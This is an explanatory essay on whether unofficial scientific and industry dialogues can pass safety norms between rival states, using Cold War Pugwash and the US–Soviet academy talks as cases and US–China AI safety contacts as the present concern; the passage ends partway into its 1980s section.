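# Can cross-border industry safety consortia pass safety norms between rival AI powers?

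## What would count as passing a safety norm to a rival state, and how could it happen?

Scientists, engineers and company staff from rival countries often keep meeting when their governments barely speak. American and Soviet physicists did so through much of the Cold War, and American and Chinese experts have held unofficial talks on AI since 2019. The organisers and funders of these meetings hope that ideas about safe conduct will spread through them and eventually change how the other state behaves. Political scientists disagree about whether that has ever happened. The question now matters in practice to the United States and China, which are competing to build the most capable AI systems and could each suffer from the other's mistakes.

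A safety norm is a shared expectation about how responsible developers or states prevent accidents or misuse, whether or not the law requires it. Examples include the expectation that a company should test a new AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and the rule that nobody enters a store of weapons-grade material alone. A safety consortium is a body through which competing organisations share safety information, set common practices or check one another.

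Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between private experts Track II. Some of these experts have influence with their governments, and the distinction between the two tracks is not sharp. For example, NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, described a Track II meeting on nuclear security held outside Beijing in July 2026. One of the two Chinese co-hosts was the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, a state body that runs the building where the delegates met.

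Transmission occurs when contact with one side leads the other to adopt a norm that it would not otherwise have adopted at that time. This includes cases where contact leads a side to adopt a rule five years earlier than it would have anyway, but excludes cases where the two sides met on friendly terms and the decision had already been made.

### Why rivals would share safety knowledge

A state often has less reason to hide lessons about accidents from a rival than to hide weapon designs, because an accident in the rival's country may cross the border. Poor security also endangers both countries, since someone who steals nuclear material or a powerful AI model from a badly guarded site in one can use it against either. Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even during a race, contact can make both countries' systems safer and lets each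 side see the other's precautions. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none, and will race harder.

A country benefits from sharing a safety practice with a rival when *d* × *L* is greater than *K*, where *d* is the fall in the chance of a serious accident or theft on the rival's side if the rival adopts the practice, *L* is the damage such an event would do to the country that shares it, and *K* is the value of any competitive advantage that the practice gives away. *K* is close to zero for better locks on a nuclear store, but it can be larger for AI because, as Sheehan points out, working out how to test for a dangerous ability sometimes comes close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is that Americans should want even an adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

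Note that *d* is zero if the rival listens politely and changes nothing. A strong reason to share is no evidence that sharing works.

Sheehan, writing after the two governments had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and any binding agreement is a bonus. That seems a sensible aim for policy, but it makes influence hard to measure. If both countries test their models out of self-interest, the result looks much the same from outside as if a norm had passed between them.

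### A ladder of outcomes

Supporters and critics of these channels often count different things as success. This section separates five outcomes, each harder to reach than the one before.

1. Contact. People from both sides met, preferably more than once and with some freedom to speak.
2. Shared vocabulary. They came to use the same terms for the same dangers, or at least learned where their terms differ.
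3. Changed practice. A company or laboratory does something it did not do before, such as running a test, reporting an incident or letting an outsider look round.
4. Changed state policy. A government alters a law, a budget, a negotiating position or its orders to its own agencies.
5. Policy that survives a crisis. The government keeps to the change once that has become costly, for instance after a military clash or a change of leader.

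Success at one level is poor evidence of success at the next. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, twelve rounds of dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in national security side by side. That is a solid result at the level of vocabulary, but the essay reports that no mechanism carries those definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. Li also claims, more broadly, that cooperation in research grew during 2025 while cooperation in policy collapsed. This would be very surprising if success at the lower levels reliably led to success at the higher ones.

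The order is not strict either, because a state can sign a rule that its own laboratories ignore, and companies can change their practices without their government knowing.

### Five routes from a meeting to a policy

A conversation among private people can end up in another state's policy in at least five ways, only some of which require anyone to change their mind.

The most familiar route is persuading officials. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, describes how this works. Officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock has made them lose faith in the old policy. They may not even be sure where their country's interest lies, so they turn to specialists. The specialists explain what causes what, which makes some options look pointless and others urgent. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, their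 view can remain influential after the shock has passed. For a norm to reach a rival state this way, specialists in that state must first take the idea from colleagues abroad and believe it.

Supplying a ready-made proposal takes less than persuading officials to act, because they have already decided to and need a text quickly. A group that has spent three years arguing about definitions, thresholds and inspection rules can give them one, and its experts shape the details because they are ready in time. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found something similar in the history of nuclear arms control. American strategists and scientists worked out the idea, Washington selected it as the basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Adler stresses that these experts were a national group of quarrelling factions with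 some common ground. On his account, the American government itself brought their ideas to the negotiations, so private meetings don't explain everything that reached the Soviet side.

Third, contact may strengthen one faction in a debate already under way inside the rival state. Reformers in a closed system may lack data, respectable allies and any proof that the other side would respond to a concession. Foreign colleagues can supply all three. In 1980 the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme brought together senior figures from East and West in a commission on disarmament. Its 1982 report argued for "common security", the view that neither side could be safe unless the other felt safe too. One member was Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Reform-minded analysts in Moscow later used the report and its standing abroad to press their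 case with the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and with Mikhail Gorbachev. But such contact also lets conservatives accuse the reformers of speaking for foreigners.

One side can also give the other a technical tool, such as a testing method or a piece of software, which the recipients can use without agreeing about anything else. The tool removes a practical objection. For example, a government can no longer oppose a nuclear test ban by saying it cannot tell an underground explosion from an earthquake once someone has installed a seismometer that can. But some official must still want the policy, and the tool doesn't give them a reason to.

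Finally, buyers, insurers or fellow members of an association can make market access or reputation depend on compliance, so a company adopts the practice to sell abroad or to avoid embarrassment among its peers. Once it has paid to comply, it has reason to want its domestic competitors to pay too, and its government may make the practice a national rule. None of this requires anyone to change their beliefs. But the pressure lasts only as long as the market stays open, and American export controls on AI chips show that governments are ready to close markets in this field.

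### Why some capitals listen and others do not

Haas called the networks he described epistemic communities and defined them by four things their members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. He distinguished them from interest groups by how they respond when new facts undermine their beliefs about cause and effect. Members of an epistemic community withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group keeps lobbying. In disputes over whaling, the whale biologists formed an epistemic community, but the whaling industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not.

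A consortium of AI companies fits this definition awkwardly. Its safety researchers might well qualify, but the firms that pay them have products to sell. Whether the consortium put research or sales first would become clear only when its own findings threatened revenue. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, noted that the theory had developed little since 1992 and that most research had looked at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time. The best-studied examples therefore differ from an industry body. If researchers pick the interesting cases, the literature will also overstate how often such communities succeed.

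Haas himself did not think experts usually win. Earlier studies had found that scientists had slight and short-lived effects on American policy, and that governments guarded their independence as closely in technical fields as in military ones. One contributor to the special issue, studying the economic settlement after the Second World War, concluded that agreement among experts mattered only in areas far from the political fight. Better knowledge can even end cooperation. The effort to coordinate international commodity agreements collapsed when a new consensus held that cooperating would bring no joint gain.

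This leaves open why the same idea reaches policymakers in one country but not in another. Political scientists who studied the end of the Cold War proposed that the answer lies in domestic structure, meaning how a country's institutions, parties and political habits are arranged. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) concludes that outside groups at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. They encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones by supplying information and ideas to a closed society, and the structure of that society determined how open it was to them.

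On this reasoning, a foreign idea needs both access to the political system and domestic allies who can win. The Soviet Union had very few points of access, all near the top, but a leader who liked an idea could change policy quickly. The United States has many, especially in Congress, but an idea that gets in must then build a coalition across institutions that check each other. West Germany was somewhere in between, with strong parties that moved slowly and then held their position.

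The spread of common security largely fits this pattern. Gorbachev was using its language by February 1986, less than four years after the Palme report. In West Germany, the idea took about ten years to become a consensus that included the conservative government. In Washington, it never became more than a minority view. Before Gorbachev took power, the same exchanges between the same sorts of people had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy.

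Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, outside groups became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them carried out. Before then, these groups had struggled to reach the few leaders who made decisions, but those leaders had the power to put a policy into effect.

China in 2026 differs from the Soviet Union of 1986, so the comparison needs care. Still, the China Focus essay describes a contrast that the theory would predict. Chinese bodies that study AI governance work close to the state, which gives them influence at home but leaves foreign partners unsure whose opinion they are hearing. In the United States, the people who attend Track II meetings and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy largely belong to separate professional worlds. If the domestic-structure argument holds, a norm could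 become policy quickly in China, but only if it interested the top leaders. In Washington, it would be heard often but have trouble lasting.

### The sceptic's case

On a skeptical view, states respond to power and cost, and experts who talk across borders only supply respectable language for what governments would have done anyway.

The most careful version, from Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, concerns the same Soviet turn. They complained that dozens of elaborate theories about ideas had competed against a very thin account of the Soviet economy. They argued that, with a fuller account, much of the apparent effect of ideas turns out to reflect material decline. In their view, intellectuals developed new ideas because the country was falling behind, and officials accepted those ideas because the decline was impossible to deny.

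Their best evidence is that Soviet officials who disliked the new ideas mostly did not fight the Soviet retreat, though they should have if those ideas had driven it. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, yet he later told an interviewer that the Soviet Union had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose the NATO countries. Igor Belousov, head of the commission that oversaw the defence industry, told colleagues during arms talks that "we need START like we need bread and water", referring to the treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Such men objected to particular concessions but had no general alternative to offer.

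The main reply is that economic decline still left leaders with considerable choice. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union just before Gorbachev, faced much the same weak economy. Under them, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in 1983 and built nuclear weapons faster. China's leaders, in roughly similar trouble, reformed the economy but kept the political system closed. Brooks and Wohlforth would answer that the pressure grew over the decade, and that even the reformers changed course only as it grew. But they concede that material pressure always leaves some uncertainty, and that ideas may explain a lot about "more finely grained decisions".

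That concession matters more than it may seem. Cost explains fairly well why Moscow had to give something up, but less well why Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections and unequal cuts, and why he justified them in terms so close to the Palme report's. If private channels have an effect, it is more likely to show in the particular form of a policy than in the decision to change course.

A second sceptical argument is that a political thaw can cause both talks and policy changes, leading participants to conclude wrongly that the talks caused the changes. Governments grant visas, let their scientists take part and tolerate awkward guests when relations are already improving. This is a real risk, but recent evidence shows that contact does not need a thaw. The nuclear security dialogue that NTI co-hosts met in July 2026 when, by NTI's account, strategic competition had derailed official engagement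 on the subject. The AI research contacts described in the China Focus essay grew during a political freeze. Neither example shows whether policy change needs a thaw, because neither has yet produced an identifiable change of policy.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Historians and political scientists test claims of this kind by process tracing. They work out what documents and events they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true, then look for them. Haas called the work "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies who belonged to the network and what they believed, follows their activities, shows their influence on decision makers at successive dates, and names the credible alternatives that this influence closed off. He also wanted researchers to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the same country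 before and after their involvement.

| Explanation | What the papers should show | What the timing should look like |
|---|---|---|
| The channel mattered | Internal papers cite its proposal before the decision; the policy repeats its wording or numbers | Change follows contact, and comparable agencies without contact lag behind |
| Power and cost | Officials argue from budgets and the military balance; people hostile to the channel reach the same conclusion | Change follows economic or military pressure, whether or not anyone met |
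| Political thaw | Leaders order better relations first, and officials then approve the meetings | Talks and policy change start together and stop together |
| Self-interest in parallel | Papers cite an accident or research at home | Both countries act at about the same time, with different details |
| Cover for a decision | A settled plan, followed by a search for experts who will support it | The experts' names appear late |

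The last row also comes from Haas. He observed that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify what they already want to do, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He added that experts invited for these reasons occasionally move the policy in a direction those leaders had not intended.

Pieces of evidence differ greatly in strength, and a little arithmetic shows why. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a historian starts with a 30 percent belief that some channel changed a state's policy. A participant then publishes a memoir that claims the credit. People who attend such meetings tend to think they mattered, so put the chance of a memoir like this at 90 percent if the channel did matter and 70 percent if it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

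(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76, or about 36 percent.

The memoir has barely moved the needle. Now suppose that the historian finds an internal government memo, written before the decision, that cites the channel's proposal. Such a memo is less likely to exist or survive in either case: say 40 percent if the channel mattered and 10 percent if it did not. Starting again from 30 percent,

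(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19, or about 63 percent.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 4 for the memo and roughly 1.3 for the memoir. Even five memoirs written independently would raise the belief only to about 60 percent, less than the single memo does. The memoirists actually sat in the same rooms and read each other's books, so their five memoirs are much weaker evidence than that.

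Missing evidence can also lower the estimate. If a participant wrote at length about those years and claimed no credit, the 30 percent would drop to about 13, since nearly every participant who had made a difference would say so. If the archives were open and complete and contained no such memo, the 30 percent would drop only to about 22.

The weakest part of this calculation is the historian's estimate of the likelihoods. Someone who suspects that officials cite foreign experts mainly as cover might put the chance of finding the memo when the channel did not matter at 30 percent instead of 10. That lowers the result to about 36 percent, making the memo no stronger as evidence than the memoir. A memo's date, and whether its author had anything to gain by the citation, can therefore matter more than its contents.

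Real evidence also varies in strength. Gorbachev told Willy Brandt, the West German Social Democrat, that Soviet new thinking drew on the Palme commission's report, among others. He was courting Brandt's party at the time and would probably have said something similar anyway, so the remark is about as useful as a claim in a memoir. Yazov's admission is stronger evidence for the sceptics. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that conservatives who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had a strong incentive to insist that the country could have carried on. Yazov's admission went against that incentive, so it is more likely to reflect what he believed.

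The best documents also tend to become available late. *The paradox of state strength* cites papers of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee from 1957 and 1960 about scientists' meetings with foreigners, which researchers could cite only after the party had fallen. Taken alone, even those papers show only that the leadership controlled contact, not that contact changed its mind. Researchers have no comparable files on Chinese AI policy, and since they couldn't have found such files even if they existed, their absence isn't evidence for or against a norm having passed. For now, researchers have to rely on public evidence: dated drafts, borrowed wording, the careers of the people involved, and comparisons between agencies or companies that had contact and others that had none.

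## Did the Pugwash meetings change Soviet and American policy on missile defence and nuclear tests?

Supporters of unofficial diplomacy often cite the Pugwash conferences as their best case. The conferences go back to a statement that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read in London on 9 July 1955. Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed it, warning that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and calling on scientists to meet and work out what to do.

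In July 1957, 22 people, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist who wanted friendlier relations with Moscow, paid for the meeting. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how it grew into a permanent organisation with one or two conferences a year. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one. They came by invitation, and the organisers liked to include people with friends in government because they planned to pass the results on quietly afterwards.

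Soviet participants had a formal duty to pass ideas from the meetings on to their leaders. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist who helped run the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation and wrote reports for the Academy's leaders and the Communist Party's Central Committee. American participants relied on personal connections. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, and after the 1958 conference he told the president that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger the country. But when the chair of the American Pugwash group promoted the conferences to Eisenhower's science adviser in 1960, the adviser replied that he was "not at all sure" of their value. Access to the president improved in 1961, when John F. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser.

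### Sealed boxes and the test ban

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a test ban. Underground tests were the hard part because a small one can be mistaken for an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. Government experts had already tried and failed to settle the matter. According to an article in Physics Today, American and Soviet specialists interpreted the same seismic data along national lines in 1959, with the Americans stressing how little a monitoring system could do.

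At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed a way round this. Each country would accept a few unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", on its territory. The Federation of American Scientists explained early in 1963 that the stations would stand in earthquake zones with their recording equipment sealed, and that an international body or the other side would control the equipment and collect the data. The host could not tamper with the record, and no foreigners would need to live on site.

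The idea reached Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, within weeks. On 29 September Kennedy and his advisers discussed a Soviet message about a moratorium on testing, which Kennedy disliked because nobody would police it. In the transcript, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (University of Virginia Press), Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, asks whether the offer includes "those automatic stations". On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept such stations. He said British scientists had raised the idea at the Pugwash meeting in London, and the Americans there had not been against it.

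Khrushchev's account is stronger evidence than most claims about private channels have. He was writing during the negotiation, to a man who could check the story with his own science adviser. He had a motive for crediting Westerners, since that made the proposal harder for Washington to refuse, and this may be why he left out the Soviet participants. But it is hard to see why he would have named Pugwash if the idea had come from his own ministries.

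Government officials then took up the details. An editor's note to Kennedy's published reply records that Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963 to relocate two of the stations, as Kennedy had asked. Nine days later, a Soviet diplomat handed over a list of 73 existing seismic stations, and his American counterpart read out suggestions for automatic stations in the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

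The boxes did not settle the dispute, because the two governments wanted them for different purposes. Moscow hoped they would replace most inspections, while Washington saw them as a supplement. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator reports that a Soviet deputy foreign minister read him a memorandum from Khrushchev setting a limit of two or three stations and two or three inspections. The United States had asked for eight to ten inspections in January and later came down to seven. By March, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the two sides were deadlocked, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections and the United States asking for seven.

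In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, so it needed neither inspectors nor the seismic boxes, a technical proposal that Pugwash had brought into the correspondence between two heads of government.

The contacts may still have helped less directly. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his relationships with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". Paul Rubinson, who wrote the American chapter in Kraft and Sachse's volume, calls the period around the treaty the high point of the Pugwash scientists' influence in Washington. The obvious rival explanation for the treaty is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev wrote in his December letter that the end of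 the crisis made it possible to solve "a far simpler question", the test ban.

Kennedy's advisers were already discussing automatic seismic stations in September 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, so the thaw that followed the crisis cannot explain where the idea came from. The crisis explains much better why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted an agreement enough to settle for a partial test ban.

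### Why a defence can speed up an arms race

The claim about missile defence is the larger one, because Pugwash scientists are said to have changed what the Soviet leadership wanted. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s some American scientists had come to think that such a system could make a country less safe, contrary to most people's first reaction.

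Their reasoning starts from deterrence. Suppose that a country feels safe only if it can land *D* warheads on an attacker after suffering a surprise attack, that a share *s* of its warheads would survive, and that the attacker's defences can shoot down *I* of the survivors. The number of warheads it needs is then

*N* = (*D* + *I*) ÷ *s*.

With invented figures of *D* = 200 and *s* = 0.3, the country needs about 667 warheads if its rival has no defences. If the rival can shoot down 200, the country needs about 1,333, so each successful interceptor requires more than three extra warheads. Nobody can know beforehand how well the interceptors will work. A cautious planner who assumes they will stop 400 builds 2,000 warheads, and the rival, who sees only the warheads, concludes that the planner is preparing to attack.

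Defences also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, of which 300 would survive a first strike. Without defences, a country that strikes first is hit by 300 in retaliation, compared with 1,000 if it waits to be attacked. If each side can shoot down 200, those numbers fall to 100 and 800. Striking first now cuts the damage by a factor of eight instead of about three, and a leader may decide that 100 is bearable.

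The argument rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that warheads are cheap compared with interceptors, which a good enough defence would reverse. The second is that both sides want only to deter. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a detailed re-examination of Evangelista's evidence, points out that Soviet planners at the time still meant to strike first if they saw an American attack coming. Planners who thought that way had little reason to worry that missile defence would make a first strike more attractive. The Americans were therefore asking their Soviet colleagues to accept a different view of nuclear war as well as a judgement about missile defence.

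### From Udaipur to Moscow

Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the American case in a paper at the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who became head of the Soviet Pugwash group that year, was unconvinced, but he grew more sympathetic later in the year after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. Rani considers this strong evidence that contact changed the mind of at least one important person. Because Soviet scientists left so little on record about their views, Rani also considers it reasonable grounds for thinking that contact changed other minds.

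Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences, in a small Soviet-American study group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* traces attempts to set one up to 1961. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, took over as chair in 1963 and obtained money from the Ford Foundation, while Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy. The group first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, off the record. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers, which fits this stage because they had almost no way to meet before 1957.

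American officials were making the same case, however, and at least one made it shortly before the Udaipur conference. On 16 January 1964, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021), Foster suggested that both countries could give up building a major ABM system, which he said would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The Soviet Union had already begun building one around Moscow.

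Three years of such talks had not persuaded the Soviet leadership by June 1967. At a summit that month in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He rejected it, saying that defensive weapons saved lives and that the two countries should start by cutting offensive ones. In September McNamara announced that the United States would build a light ABM system, giving China as the reason.

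Doty's group met again in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. The American minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), are probably the most useful document in the case. The Soviet side proposed the agenda, and its third item was "Ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin." Six months after Kosygin had refused to start with defences, senior Soviet academicians were proposing to discuss limits on them.

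Doty and Ruina presented the group with the argument that each side guesses conservatively at what the other is doing and overreacts, so both spend more and end up less secure. The United States was already working on missiles with several warheads each, and George Rathjens, a defence analyst, said this was a response to Soviet ABM work. Aleksandr Shchukin, an electrical engineer, did not accept that the Soviet work had triggered the American work.

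The same minutes also suggest that both sides, not only the Soviets, changed their views. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian, said he was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. He added that Soviet proposals had always treated the two together. Wiesner conceded that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess what ABM systems would do, and agreed that the two belonged together. Millionshchikov called the American change "a definite advance". Each side came away believing that the other had changed its position, and both seem to have been partly right.

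Participants also disagreed about older ideas. In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed that each side keep a small force of missiles as an "umbrella" while it disarmed. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its own discussions had inspired him, but it offered no document from Gromyko's side as evidence. Wiesner spoke in Moscow as though he had suggested the umbrella himself and had meant 100 to 200 rockets. Doty dismissed the Soviet version as not concrete.

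### What explains the 1972 treaty?

Official negotiations opened in November 1969, and the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty remained in force through several periods of bad relations and the collapse of the Soviet Union, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

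von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, gives the participants' version. American scientists made the case in 1964, and then Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, helped to bring their government round. Both men were well placed to do so. But Rani found only very limited evidence that scientists appealed directly to the leadership. Soviet officials did later defend the treaty in terms close to the American argument. They may have believed it, or they may have used the Americans' own language because it made negotiating easier.

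One rival explanation is that the Soviet missile defence system was ineffective. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, thought in May 1966 that a "very small number of missiles" carrying decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow defences. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes his memo and adds that the designers had planned for an attack by only six or seven missiles. If the Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up almost nothing by accepting a limit. The expense of building a better system also supports this explanation.

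Poor performance and high cost gave Moscow good reason to stop building its system, but less reason to sign a treaty, because it could have stopped without one. A treaty would also limit the Americans, which is where the argument from leverage applies. In June 1968, days after the US Senate voted to keep funding the American system, Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to talk. During the negotiations, the Soviet side offered to settle defences first and leave offensive missiles for later, which suggests that its aim was to stop the American system. In *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, Burr (2001) explains that President Richard Nixon's officials also saw value in the treaty, because it could help check the growth of Soviet offensive forces.

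The timing fits leverage at least as well as persuasion. The Soviet agenda for the December 1967 meeting came six months before the Senate vote, but three months after McNamara's announcement. The treaty's terms do not settle the question either. Someone could want a very low ceiling because they were convinced by the argument about arms races, or because they feared that American engineers were better.

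The other serious rival explanation is that official channels persuaded Soviet leaders. They heard the case against missile defence from Foster in 1964, from Johnson and McNamara in 1967, and then during more than two years of negotiations. Adler's account, in which the American government itself carried its experts' ideas into the talks, does not depend on Pugwash. The best reply is that Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect a trick when the American defence secretary told them not to defend their capital. Rani argues that American scientists, by contrast, could put the case in terms of Soviet interests, over many meetings, to people who had come to believe they were sincere.

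Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders had already given up on the technology and would have agreed anyway. In the other, they still had hopes for it and needed to hear the strategic argument before they would give it up. Even then, the argument might have reached them mainly through officials. If the chance that the scientists' version was decisive in that case is 60 percent, which seems generous, the chance that the treaty depended on the scientists is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. That is high for a few small meetings funded by foundations, but it means the treaty probably didn't depend on them.

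### Who was using whom?

Critics have also doubted whether the Soviet participants were free to be persuaded. Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse shows how closely the Party managed them at first. The Central Committee's inner leadership approved all four members of the 1957 delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator but also watched the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Within about five weeks of the conference, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement, on Party orders, that praised the Pugwash initiative and backed the latest Soviet proposal, a halt to testing without inspections. In his report to his superiors, Topchiev described both fierce political arguments and the "common language" of scientists. Lüscher thinks he needed the arguments to show he had conceded nothing and the common language to justify going again.

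Agreement with that delegation proved very little, since the Party had approved both its members and what they would say. The Party's control later loosened, and Millionshchikov's group had more freedom to set its own agenda. Evangelista describes a 1967 conference at which a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against it. Their disagreement in front of foreigners suggests that the delegation was not fully scripted.

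Western governments also involved themselves in the meetings. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at that year's conference. In 1965 it learned that the State Department discreetly briefed the American participants but sent no official representative, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting". Before the December 1967 talks, Doty's group met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Nearly all the Russia specialists present thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviets into official talks. Two days later, Doty (1967) wrote to Millionshchikov with a summary of American concerns and a list of questions.

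Meanwhile, Washington had cooled towards Pugwash itself. A Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd had portrayed the American participants in 1961 as dupes of Soviet propaganda. In 1964 the White House refused to send the conference a message of greeting, and Thompson, who had asked about the automatic stations, complained that its public statement served Soviet propaganda. Rubinson describes the American scientists as slow to take such criticism seriously. They worried far more about rumours that the CIA was funding them. The study group avoided much of this trouble because it was small, met in private, and did not have to agree on a public statement.

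People who defended the channel saw official interest as its purpose. In 1965 the physicist Alvin Weinberg warned the head of the American group against losing the State Department's goodwill, arguing that Pugwash was most useful as an informal sounding board for ideas that were not yet policy. Soviet scientists likewise needed the Party's trust, or they would have had nobody to report to. At the Moscow meeting several extra Soviet listeners sat at the back without joining the discussion, and Rani suggests that this monitoring exposed Soviet leaders to the argument. It also mattered who took part. One of the Americans was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and, as the National Security Archive notes, a White House consultant. Thirteen months later he was Nixon's national security adviser. Shchukin later joined the Soviet delegation at the official talks.

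But the closer the participants were to power, the harder it is to tell whether they were persuading their government or speaking for it. Before the Moscow meeting, a National Security Council staff member wrote that Millionshchikov's agreement to meet was "a sign of interest" but could also be a "fishing expedition" ahead of official talks (National Security Council, 1967). The same doubt applies to the agenda item about keeping defences thin. The academicians may have been arguing for something their leaders had not yet accepted, or the leaders may have already decided and sent them to see how the Americans would react. The minutes can't resolve this because the Americans wrote them. Resolving it would require a Soviet document from the second half of 1967 showing who proposed the item and who approved it.

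## What did American and Soviet scientists achieve by taking measurements together?

Historians have more evidence for the 1980s than for the Pugwash years, because some of the Soviet leadership's decisions are now public. On 16 December 1980, the secretaries of the Communist Party's Central Committee voted to let the Soviet Academy of Sciences open talks on arms limitation with its American counterpart. *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (CPSU Central Committee, 1980) records the decision and the Party's conditions. The Academy had to agree its delegates' names and instructions with the foreign ministry, then submit them for approval.

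The American side was the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up that May. The Americans had broken off joint meetings early in 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ordinary research exchanges also fell, from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, because the American funder cut its budget, according to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). CISAC and a matching Soviet group nevertheless met from June 1981, usually twice a year. CISAC added a dialogue with China in 1988.

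Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, took over the Soviet group in 1982. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet Space Research Institute, was another active member. Unlike the Soviet scientists of the 1960s, Velikhov had a personal relationship with the country's next leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He travelled to London with Gorbachev in 1984, the year before Gorbachev took power.

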